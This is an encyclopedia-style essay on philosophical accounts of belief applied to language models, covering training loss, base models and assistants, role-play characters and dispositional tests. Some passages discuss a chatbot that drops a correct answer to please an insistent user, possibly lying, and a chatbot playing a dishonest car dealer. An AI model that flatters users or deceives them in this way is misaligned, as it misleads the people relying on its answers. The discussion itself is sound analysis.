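# Philosophical accounts of belief applied to language models trained on next-token prediction

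## Belief and next-token prediction

In philosophy, to believe a claim is to take it to be true. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and philosophers disagree about whether such a network, or a chatbot that runs on one, believes any of the claims in its output. They mostly agree about how the models work but not about what belief requires, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed. Some judge whether a system has beliefs by what it is disposed to do, or by what best explains its behaviour. Others require something inside the system, or a history in which the world could correct it.

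### Taking a claim to be true

In everyday English, "I believe that..." often signals either a strong, faith-like conviction or uncertainty, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*. Philosophers use "belief" without implying either. In their sense, a person can believe that she has a head and that there is a coffee mug on the desk without thinking about either (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, 2006).

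In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagined a man who tells a friend that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, and a computer program that gives her the same answer. The man believes it, and this section concerns questions such as whether the program does too.

A belief has two parts, an attitude and a claim. People can have different attitudes toward the same claim. For example, one person may believe that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, while another doubts it and a third hopes it is true. The same claim can also be expressed in different sentences. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" mean the same thing, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief. This matters for language models because their training data consists of sentences, which are distinct from the claims they express.

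Unlike a desire, a belief ought to match the world. If Burundi is not in the south, someone who believed it was there has made a mistake, but someone who only wanted it to be there has not. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit".

Supposition can be hard to tell apart from belief. For the sake of an argument or a novel, someone can suppose that Burundi lies north of Rwanda and work out what trade routes would follow, without being wrong about geography. During the exercise, her reasoning may look just like that of a person who falsely believes it. The difference shows in what she does outside the exercise, such as booking a flight, when she no longer relies on the supposition.

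Knowledge requires more than belief, since a person can believe something false but cannot know it. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. The philosopher Edmund Gettier attacked this analysis in 1963, but most later accounts still treat knowledge as a kind of belief.

A geography teacher believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda even while she is asleep. Philosophers call a belief that persists when the person isn't thinking about it *dispositional* (or standing). When a pupil asks and the thought comes to mind, she has the belief *occurrently*. Many standing beliefs have probably never been occurrent. Most people who believe that there are eight planets also believe, in some sense, that there are fewer than eleven, without ever having thought about it.

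Philosophers represent a person's confidence in a claim with a *credence*, a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the standard definition, someone who would pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.75. Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to plain belief. A person with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose. On some views, she may still not believe that she will lose, because she regards the outcome as open.

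### Three accounts of what more it takes

Almost everyone can accept the definition so far. The accounts below try to say what taking a claim to be true consists in.

*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe a claim is to be disposed to act, and on more liberal versions of the view to think and feel, as if it were true. The teacher believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda because she would say so if asked, would drive south from Kigali to get there, and would be surprised by a map that showed otherwise.

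*Interpretationists* hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with other beliefs and desires, best explains its behaviour. On this view, a teacher believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda if attributing that belief to her explains her answers and her driving better than any rival attribution does.

*Representationalists* hold that believing a claim requires an inner state that represents the claim and plays the right part in reasoning and action. On this view, the teacher believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda because something in her head represents that fact, and she draws on it when she answers the pupil or plans the drive.

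(A warning about words: a *dispositional belief* is one that persists while nobody is thinking about it, and philosophers of every school can accept that there are such beliefs. *Dispositionalism* is a theory about what all beliefs are.)

All three accounts give the same answer for the teacher, so we only have to choose between them when we ask about machines. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini, much of the classic literature held that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only on a sufficiently dispositionalist account, or only in a borrowed sense. They think language models challenge that assumption, because a system with complex enough representations might count as a believer on a wider range of theories. A minority of philosophers, the eliminativists, hold that neither people nor machines have beliefs, and that a mature neuroscience will not need the word.

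### How a network learns to predict text

The arithmetic of language models is simpler than their reputation suggests. It begins with *tokens*, the units into which a program cuts text: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given a context, meaning the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary,

p(next token | context),

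and these probabilities sum to 1. Take the context "The country to the south of Rwanda is". The network might give 0.7 to "Burundi", a few hundredths each to "a" and "Tanzania", and almost nothing to "aardvark".

During training, the text already exists, so the right continuation is there to compare with. Suppose the next token in the document is "Burundi". The training program then computes the *loss*, a penalty for the prediction:

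loss = −log p(actual next token | context).

With the natural logarithm, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.7 on the actual next token gives a loss of 0.357 nats. A probability of 0.9 would have given 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 would have given 4.605, so the formula penalizes confident error much more than mild doubt. It uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. The other tokens affect the loss indirectly, because any probability assigned to them is unavailable for "Burundi".

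Next the program uses gradient descent to adjust the *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how the network turns a context into probabilities. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The network gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the actual next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gave that token. When "Burundi" has probability 0.7, the slope is −0.3; at 0.9 it is −0.1. Good predictions therefore change the network less than bad ones. Over trillions of words, these small adjustments produce everything the model can do at this stage.

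The loss formula does not include truth, so a network can sometimes achieve the lowest loss by favoring a false statement. Suppose a certain opening phrase leads to a popular misconception in 60% of the documents that contain it and to the correct statement in the other 40%. If nothing else in the context distinguishes the two groups, the average loss is lowest, at 0.673 nats, when the network gives the misconception a probability of 0.6. If it instead gave the correct statement a probability of 0.9, the average loss would be 1.424 nats. Goldstein and Levinstein say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that this phase of training exerts no direct pressure to represent the world or to represent truth.

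Training may still exert such pressure indirectly, because the context usually contains something else that distinguishes the documents. A network that can tell a textbook from a joke forum can assign different probabilities in each and lower its loss on both, and keeping track of what the text is about may well lower the loss further. The loss formula determines what training rewards, but not which internal workings earn the reward. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the inference from "its training minimised prediction error" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason" the "redescription fallacy". They are right that this inference fails, but low loss does not prove that a network reasons or has beliefs either.

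A trained network produces only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, another program picks a token, adds it to the context, and runs the network again. The program can pick the most probable token every time, or it can *sample*, which means picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If "Burundi" has a probability of 0.7, sampling picks a different token three times in ten.

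Programmers can also sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature. Suppose "Burundi" and "Tanzania" are the only candidates, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises "Burundi" to about 0.84 without changing the network. So the steadiness of a model's answers partly reflects the temperature someone chose, and a single answer is weak evidence about the probabilities behind it.

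The 0.7 is the probability of a token, not a credence of 0.7 that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The sentence could also have continued truthfully with "a small landlocked state", and any probability assigned to "a" reduces what is left for "Burundi" without reflecting doubt about geography. Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street that this difference between a token's probability and confidence in a claim makes output probabilities an unreliable guide to credence.

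A model's weights stay fixed after training and are the same for every user and prompt. Its *activations* are the temporary numbers it computes, layer by layer, to get from a particular context to its probabilities, so they vary with the context. Comparing weights to standing beliefs and activations to occurrent ones gives a reasonable picture, but it assumes that a belief is a stored item the system retrieves when needed, which a dispositionalist has no reason to accept.

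### Base model, assistant and agent

This process produces a *base model*, which Millière and Buckner describe as a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". When asked which country lies south of Rwanda, it may well continue with another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. In his 2022 paper, Shanahan explained how developers could avoid this by adding a hidden preamble, a short script in which a knowledgeable AI answers a user's questions, so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

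An *assistant* is a base model further trained for conversation. Typically, developers first train it on examples of prompts with good responses. Then people or other AI systems rate its responses, and the developers adjust its weights to make highly rated responses more likely. This second step changes the training objective, because a response can now score well without resembling the text that would have followed the prompt on the internet.

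An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. Its outputs have effects, and it receives the results as input. An agent asked about Rwanda's neighbours can give an answer, fetch a map, and change its answer if the map conflicts with it.

Some philosophers think that whether a system can be said to have beliefs depends partly on what builders have added to the language model. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) describes the bare model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and says it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. He finds talk of the bare model's beliefs misleading, but he thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as builders add conversation, then vision and tools, then a real or simulated body.

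The leading systems of 2026 are trained on much more than next-token prediction. Gains in capability increasingly come from training after the initial phase, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The most advanced models are also trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, often by rewarding final answers that a program can check. An argument that starts from "it was only ever trained to predict text" may therefore be sound for a base model but have a false premise when applied to the assistant made from it. Evidence that a base model has beliefs doesn't automatically apply to the assistant either, because later training changes the weights, and with them whatever the evidence was about.

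### What an attribution has to fix

An *attribution* is a statement that a particular system believes a particular claim. "ChatGPT believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda" sounds like an attribution, but it leaves four things unspecified, and people who argue over such sentences have often made different assumptions about them.

When someone attributes a belief to a language model, the *bearer*, the thing that is supposed to have the belief, could be the base model, the assistant, one conversation with the assistant, or a character the assistant is playing in that conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that they move freely between the network and the chatbot, but they take questions about representation to be primarily about the network and questions about action to be about the chatbot.

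Shanahan considers it a profound category mistake to confuse knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, which is a claim about two countries, with knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word, which is a claim about text.

The account of belief determines what the evidence has to show. On a dispositional account, a hundred correct answers to a hundred rewordings of a question are direct evidence about whether a system has the belief, because they test whether it is disposed to give that answer. A representationalist would treat them as at most a reason to examine the system's internal states.

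Suppose one researcher says that a base model believes Burundi lies south of Rwanda. She relies on a representationalist account of belief, and she has found a pattern in the model's activations that tracks where countries are. Altering the pattern alters the model's answers. A colleague objects that the assistant built from that model lacks the disposition to stand by the claim, because it said "Tanzania" yesterday when a user insisted on it. They could both be right, because they are describing different systems, the base model and the assistant, and relying on different accounts of belief and different evidence.

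## Choosing which system to judge

A base model can continue an astronomy textbook and a flat-earth pamphlet equally well, because its training text contained both kinds of writing. That makes it hard to say what the model believes about the shape of the Earth. The table gives invented probabilities for the token after "The shape of the Earth is" when those words follow a page of the textbook and when they follow a page of the pamphlet.

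| Next token | After the textbook | After the pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| "round" | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| "flat" | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| anything else | 0.199 | 0.07 |

Both columns are good predictions. If the pamphlet's next word is "flat", the loss is 0.105 nats. The loss would have been 6.9 nats if the network had used its textbook probabilities for the pamphlet, so training pushes the network to fit its predictions to the writer of each text.

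Averaging the two columns wouldn't give the model's opinion either, because the average depends on which texts we chose to feed in. The average probability of "round" is 0.415 with equal numbers of textbooks and pamphlets, and 0.723 with nine textbooks to every pamphlet. Giving the network only the words "The shape of the Earth is" also doesn't help, since the result then reflects the mixture of documents in which those words appear.

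The network may still contain some record of the Earth's real shape, but researchers have to look at its activations to find out. Anyone who wants to judge beliefs by outputs needs to choose a system whose outputs express one view.

### The bare model and the system around it

Shanahan notes that a model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The model does the same thing in both cases, even though the first answer is a fact about the Moon and the second is a fact about a novel. He grants that a bare model encodes knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But if someone said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, we would take it as a figure of speech.

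He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, meaning the model together with the hidden preamble and the program that manages the conversation. For a simple question-answering system he still answers no, because he thinks a believer must be able to update on evidence from the world. In his 2024 clarification, he objects to ascribing beliefs to the bare model because it is passive, whereas belief is closely tied to behaviour.

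Passivity can't be the whole objection, since the sleeping geography teacher is passive too and still has her belief about Burundi. But she can use that belief when she wakes up without anyone adding a part to her, while a bare model needs someone to write the surrounding program and choose the opening text. Those choices affect which view the system expresses. The same weights will probably answer that the Earth is round if the opening text introduces a knowledgeable AI, and that it is flat if the text introduces a flat-earth lecturer. That is a good reason to count the opening text as part of whatever has the belief.

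The best reason to judge the bare model anyway is that every system built on it uses the same weights. If thousands of separate conversations all produce "Burundi", and nothing in their opening texts mentions Africa, the shared weights explain that output.

### The character

Perhaps the belief belongs to the character that the chatbot plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as role-playing. A hidden preamble sketches a character, the conversation fills in the details, and the model continues the text as such a character would. They call these characters *simulacra*. The *simulator* that produces them is the base model together with sampling and a user interface.

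On their account, the simulator has no beliefs. They hold that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM", even though a chatbot that users have coaxed into making threats can seem to reveal the real model behind a mask. They also don't think the chatbot literally believes what its character says. They imagine a chatbot whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France as the champions. In their terms, it is playing a helpful, truthful person who believes France are the champions, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have believed that.

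Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who knows her part in advance, because the text so far usually fits many characters and nothing has yet selected one of them. They illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking questions. The chatbot doesn't pick an object at the start. It generates each answer to be consistent with its earlier ones, so fewer and fewer objects fit as the game goes on. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, whereas a person who had been thinking of a key would say "key" both times.

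Say that three objects still fit, and that the network gives "key" a probability of 0.4, "coin" 0.35 and "spoon" 0.25 (these numbers are also invented). Two independently sampled replies will name different objects with probability

1 − (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.655.

If the program always picks the most probable token, though, the reply will be "key" every time. So while different replies show that the chatbot had not settled on an object, identical replies leave the question open. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that lets students see the effect in a shortened version of the game.

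Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot could avoid this by writing the object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Models that reason in writing before they answer could do this if the surrounding program keeps the reasoning in the context for later turns.

A character's opinions can be as unsettled as the object in the game. Suppose nothing in a conversation bears on whether the assistant thinks Pluto should count as a planet, and ten regenerated replies split six to four. It would be a mistake to report whichever reply the user saw first as what the assistant had believed all along.

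Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to distinguish kinds of false statement. If a chatbot is making something up, its regenerated replies will vary widely in meaning. If it is playing an honest character but its weights contain wrong information, the replies will mostly agree. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may also give consistent replies within one conversation, so Shanahan and colleagues compare replies across conversations. The dealer has to mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, so a person who plays both buyers can detect the deception.

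Their account is about base models. They say it is unclear how well it applies after further training, which might break down the distinction between simulator and simulacra. This uncertainty matters for today's assistants, because developers train them further to keep to a default character.

Keeling and Street (2026) go further in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, arguing that characters plausibly do have beliefs if interpretationism is right. They compare a chat with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from what the queen wants, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's ideas about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she drops the role. Since the two players' minds explain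 everything, there is no need to add minds for the queen and the bard.

They argue that in a chat, nobody stands behind the character as Roberta stands behind the queen, since successive replies may come from different copies of a model or from different models. They also cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues (2026) that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, models with further training behave much like base models. They conclude that the character is the best candidate for having the beliefs.

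I find the argument least convincing when a chatbot changes roles. Suppose a user tells an assistant to play a villain and later tells it to stop. The villain's beliefs don't explain why the assistant returns to its usual role. Something that lasts through both roles would explain this better, and anyone who thinks further training has produced it will treat the villain the way Keeling and Street treat the queen.

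### The conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that we talk to virtual entities tied to "conversation-based memory threads". (He credits them with *quasi-beliefs*, which he attributes on behaviour alone.) Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, goes through the alternatives that Chalmers rejects:

- **The model.** Its weights are only numbers, and they produce no replies until hardware runs them.
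- **The hardware.** One machine handles many users' conversations, and a company can move a conversation to another machine without the user noticing.
- **The virtual instance**, meaning one model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever machines. A service can switch models halfway through, for example to send a hard question to a slower reasoning model, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

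This leaves the *thread*, a series of processing steps, each of which passes the conversation so far to the next. Chalmers regards this transfer as roughly a kind of memory.

In a 2025 passage that Keeling and Street quote, the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that ten replies in one conversation might come from ten data centres. Only the transcript connects them, which he thinks is too little, so he concludes that the lasting companion is an illusion. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that more than the transcript carries over, because attention heads, the parts of a network that draw on earlier tokens, pass along much richer information. On this view, the virtual instance is the better candidate, and switching models brings in a new mind.

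The dispute is partly about what can be rebuilt from a transcript. A second copy of the same model can read the transcript and recompute essentially the same activations, wherever it runs, but a different model will compute different ones. So moving a conversation from a server in Vancouver to one in Virginia should not change what it believes, but switching models might. A careful tester will therefore record which model produced each reply.

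Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related way to deal with unstable outputs, which is to treat each session with a model as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If someone asks for poetry on Monday and chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and doesn't care about poetry. A co-author of the philosopher Harvey Lederman defends this view in a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, and suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that fits the whole model.

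If a model outputs in one session that Burundi lies south of Rwanda and in another that Tanzania does, then on this proposal the sessions are two agents that disagree, and neither contradicts itself. This is plausible, but it means that disagreement between sessions can never count against attributing a belief to either agent. The evidence has to come from within a session, where the agent should stick to what it said unless it gets a reason to change.

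One objection is that such agents are too short-lived to believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein raise it about agents whose sessions start from a blank slate, because these agents build up no stable set of beliefs across sessions. When discussing whether models can learn, they also reply that a model can update its beliefs during a session even though it doesn't keep them afterwards, and that humans often forget some of their beliefs too.

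I think the reply answers the claim that a belief has to last, since someone can believe for ten minutes that her train is late. It answers the complaint about accumulation less well, because a person who forgets one thing keeps most of the rest, while everything learned in a session without memory is lost when it ends. The weights still lead the next session to "Burundi", however. The session is therefore a good bearer for beliefs about what came up in the conversation ("the user is allergic to nuts") and a poor one for beliefs about geography.

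A chatbot's apparent beliefs can also change within a conversation. Congdon points out that one instruction to play a villain can invert them. One response is to divide conversations by persona. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes an *instance-persona* view, on which the candidate mind is a stretch of one model's run on one conversation with a constant persona. A *model-persona* view groups such stretches from different conversations, which is closer to what people seem to mean when they say "Claude believes that...".

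### The agent with its tools and memory

Developers can also give an agent a place to keep notes between sessions. Suppose a coding agent writes "the test server is down" in its notes and runs its tests elsewhere for the next week. If someone deletes the note, the agent will try the test server again in its next session, even though its weights haven't changed. If someone replaces the model but leaves the note, the new model will probably keep avoiding the server. The belief that the server is down seems to belong to the whole system, including the notes.

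The reason to choose this system is that it acts. Goldstein and Levinstein say it seems natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the current state of the code, because it makes a plan, runs tests and tries something else when they fail. The risk is attributing a belief to the model when the information is in the agent's notes, since the same model tested without those notes may show no sign of the belief.

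### How a wrong choice shows

Suppose an assistant says that the Earth is round, and then, at the user's request, writes a flat-earther's speech that says it is flat. The two statements belong to different characters, so they don't show that one believer has contradictory beliefs. Attributing them to different characters requires evidence, such as the user's request for a speech, or the assistant saying again that the Earth is round once the speech is over. If the assistant said that the Earth is flat only because the user kept insisting, there was no second character, and the contradiction counts against attributing to the assistant the belief that the Earth is round.

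A model's answer can also be stable because of its instructions rather than a firm belief of the model. Suppose a company's support assistant says in 100 out of 100 conversations that a battery is safe to charge overnight. The company may have put that sentence in the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions at the start of every conversation. A tester can measure the sentence's effect by deleting it and running the same 100 conversations again. If the assistant now gives that answer in only 54 of them, much of the stability came from the prompt. The company can still claim that its support assistant believes the battery is safe, but it has no grounds to expect the same answer from another company's product that runs on the same model.

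## Testing for dispositions to act

A tester can put questions to the chosen system and watch what it does. Dispositionalists hold that having a belief consists in being ready to say and do the right things, so a complete record of the system's dispositions would settle what it believes, regardless of anything hidden inside it. Most people would make the weaker claim that the test results are evidence of what the system believes.

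### Acting as if a claim were true

The philosopher Frank Ramsey measured belief by action in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right, and who sees someone across the fields he could ask. The further he is willing to walk to ask, the less sure he must be. Let r be the value to him of taking the right road, w the value of taking the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d. If d is the furthest he would go, his confidence in the road is

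p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

So if the right road is worth 10 more to him than the wrong one, and he would put up with a cost of at most 2 to ask, his confidence is 0.8. (Ramsey's remarks on action also inspired *success semantics*, a later theory of what beliefs are about.)

Gilbert Ryle described a wider range of dispositions in a 1949 passage that Schwitzgebel (2000) quotes in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so, objects when others deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She is also "prone to skate warily, to shudder" and to warn other skaters. Someone who said the ice was thin and then skated happily to the middle of the pond would fit only the first half of this description.

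Later dispositionalists offered definitions, two of which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*. Ruth Barcan Marcus wrote in 1990 that a person believes something just in case, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. Robert Stalnaker had defined belief and desire together in 1984:

- Someone *desires* that P if she is disposed to do things that would probably make P true, provided that her beliefs are true.
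- Someone *believes* that P if she is disposed to do things that would probably get her what she desires, provided that P and her other beliefs are true.

Suppose the geography teacher wants to reach Burundi and drives south from Kigali. This will get her there if Burundi lies south of Rwanda, but not if it lies north. Given what she wants, her readiness to drive south is part of believing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda.

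### Dispositions to feel, and cases in between

Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to being hot-tempered. A person is hot-tempered if they fit the dispositions people associate with the trait well enough, such as reacting angrily to small provocations and cooling off slowly. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions a *dispositional stereotype*, and he thinks that to believe something is to fit the stereotype for that belief.

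His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Its stereotype includes behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, and cognitive ones, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. It also includes *phenomenal* dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the belief.

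A missing disposition doesn't always count against the belief. Joe is stingy with his beer and won't offer any to a thirsty guest, but he still believes he has some. Schwitzgebel excuses such a failure when it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances. Joe's is, because he would fit the stereotype for that belief again as soon as the guest left. If Joe denied having beer for no reason that anyone could find, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too, and the denial would count against the belief.

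Some people only partly fit the stereotype for a belief. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, will agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but when she speaks Spanish she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine for a male anarchist. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the rule or that she doesn't. He calls such cases *in-between* believing. He distinguishes them from moderate confidence, such as being 60% sure, because Ellen is quite sure of the rule when someone asks her about it but doesn't apply it when she talks about male anarchists. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel gives the same verdict on people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they assumed otherwise.

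Schwitzgebel counts this as an advantage over representationalism, because a stored representation seems to be either present or absent. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. A representationalist can say instead that Ellen has stored both the rule and the exceptions but doesn't retrieve the exceptions when someone asks about the rule. Schwitzgebel would reply that once we have described everything Ellen is disposed to do, think and feel, there are no further facts to report.

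Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call dispositional theories *wide* if they require believers to be disposed to have conscious experiences, and *narrow* if they don't. The simplest narrow theories include only dispositions to behave, but others can also include dispositions to draw conclusions or form plans. On Schwitzgebel's wide theory, a machine that behaved exactly like a believer but experienced nothing would be at best an in-between case of belief.

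Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires conscious experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account of belief because people who ask what a friend believes also care about what she privately thinks and feels. He expects intuitions to differ about whether creatures that feel nothing have beliefs. If intuitions do differ, the alien example doesn't settle whether belief requires experience.

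### No behaviour without desires

In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pointed out that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep the water off. Someone who likes getting wet may believe just as firmly that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home.

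Anyone who hoped to define belief purely in terms of outward behaviour faced a serious problem, because any account of what a believer will do has to mention her other beliefs and desires. Dispositionalists like Schwitzgebel have given up that hope, and freely mention other mental states when they describe a disposition. Stalnaker also accepts this dependence, and defines belief and desire in terms of each other. His definitions can be used to identify a belief from someone's behaviour only if she wants something.

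### What a base model could want

Under Stalnaker's definition, a base model believes that the Earth is round if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires in a world where the Earth is round. If the model has no desires, we could say that any output satisfies all of them, in which case the model believes both that the Earth is round and that it is flat. Or we could say that no output satisfies any of them, in which case it believes nothing. Either way, we can't use the definition to tell one belief from another, however accurate the model's outputs are.

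One repair is to say that the model desires to produce likely text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats low predictive loss as a goal that language models achieve. It reports a standard explanation that they do so by representing features of the world, such as colours and spatial relations, and using these representations to help select what text to output.

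Under Stalnaker's definition, a desire for likely text gives the model beliefs about documents rather than about the things they describe. A model that continues the flat-earth pamphlet with "flat" satisfies this desire in any world where the pamphlet's next word is "flat", whatever shape the Earth is. Astronomers would have written different textbooks if the Earth had been flat, but the desire gives the model no reason to favor the textbook over the pamphlet. If the network contains a representation of the Earth's real shape, a representationalist can treat that as evidence of a belief about the Earth's shape, but representationalism is a different account of belief.

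It is also doubtful that the model has this desire. A woman who bet money on predicting each next word of a story she was writing would soon start writing something monotonous. A base model generating text could make its later tokens easy to predict in the same way, but its training didn't reward this, because the loss always compared its predictions with text that already existed. Text sampled from a good base model at a temperature of 1 is about as varied as what people write. So the model lacks the disposition to bring about likely text by the means available to it, which Stalnaker's definition requires for this desire.

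A better fix is to base the goal we attribute to the system on its context. If the opening text introduces a knowledgeable AI that answers questions, the system's outputs fit a desire to give correct answers. The shape of the Earth then matters, because "round" is a correct answer only if the Earth is round. The drawback is that the test may identify a different believer when the opening text changes.

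Goldstein and Levinstein worry that an agent whose user sets its goals has desires that are "parasitic on explicit instructions". This worry seems overstated when the aim is to identify beliefs. A courier who drives to Burundi only on her employer's orders still relies on her own belief about where it is. Their more serious worry is that pretraining, later training, hidden instructions and the user's requests all shape an agent's behaviour, with no clear order of priority among the resulting goals. If nobody can tell which goal the agent is acting on, the same output will fit several beliefs.

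The assistant changed its answer to "Tanzania" when a user insisted. If its goal was to answer correctly, it no longer believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, or never did. If its goal was to please the user, it may still believe this but not say so. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this second explanation for unstable outputs in general, in which case the instability would be evidence of lying. A tester could look for the difference by having the user ask, later in the same conversation, for driving directions from Kigali to Bujumbura, Burundi's largest city. A wrong route wouldn't please someone who wants to get there. If the directions lead south into Burundi, the assistant was probably trying to please the user when it said "Tanzania".

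### Whether writing counts as acting

Testing a language model's dispositions through its text assumes that producing text is a way of acting. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel points out that whether a model can have beliefs depends on which dispositions a theory includes. If belief requires dispositions to move a body in the world we share, robots might have beliefs but a text-only model could not. If linguistic dispositions are enough, a text-only model could have them too.

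Goldstein and Levinstein argue that being limited to text does not prevent a language model from having beliefs and desires. Much of what people do today takes place in text, and a human who could act only through text could, in their view, still have beliefs and desires. They add that an objection based on this limit is fragile, because engineers can connect a language model to a body. Google's PaLM-E, for example, combines a language model with a robotic limb that can pick out a bag of crisps from the things on a counter when someone asks for it.

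The argument about the text-bound human is convincing, but some text is better evidence of belief than other text. Ryle's skater can tell people that the ice is thin, and she can also skate warily. Similarly, a chatbot can output "the ice is thin", and it can also write directions for crossing the pond that keep to the edge without mentioning the ice. The chatbot uses the claim only when it writes the directions. A system could have learned the sentence as a stock reply and still write directions that lead straight across the middle.

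### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that people will need a way to talk about what machines take to be true long before anyone settles whether machines are conscious. He proposes the term *belief\**, pronounced "belief-star", for having the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour. A language model might have the belief\* that P if it meets these conditions:

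- When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or something similar.
- It frequently does the same when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely outputs denials of P, claims of ignorance about P, or denials of what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs\*.
- When P and its other beliefs\* plainly imply some further claim, and that claim matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs the claim or gets into a state that makes doing so easier.
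- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

He has long illustrated this with two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. He was already contrasting them in 2023, when GPT-4 kept giving Paris as the capital even if a user suggested Nice, and planned trips accordingly. In March 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. The reply first named iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Other attempts were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. He concluded that such models probably had the belief\* about Paris but not the one about cobalt.

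The companies have since replaced the models in the cobalt example, but a system can still have a belief\* about one subject and only unsteady responses about another. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect a sharp boundary between the two. He thinks an attribution of belief\* only needs to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

### Agents in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some systems already fully meet narrow dispositionalism's conditions for belief. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A program records each agent's observations as sentences in a file called its memory stream. The language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and uses them to plan the agent's day.

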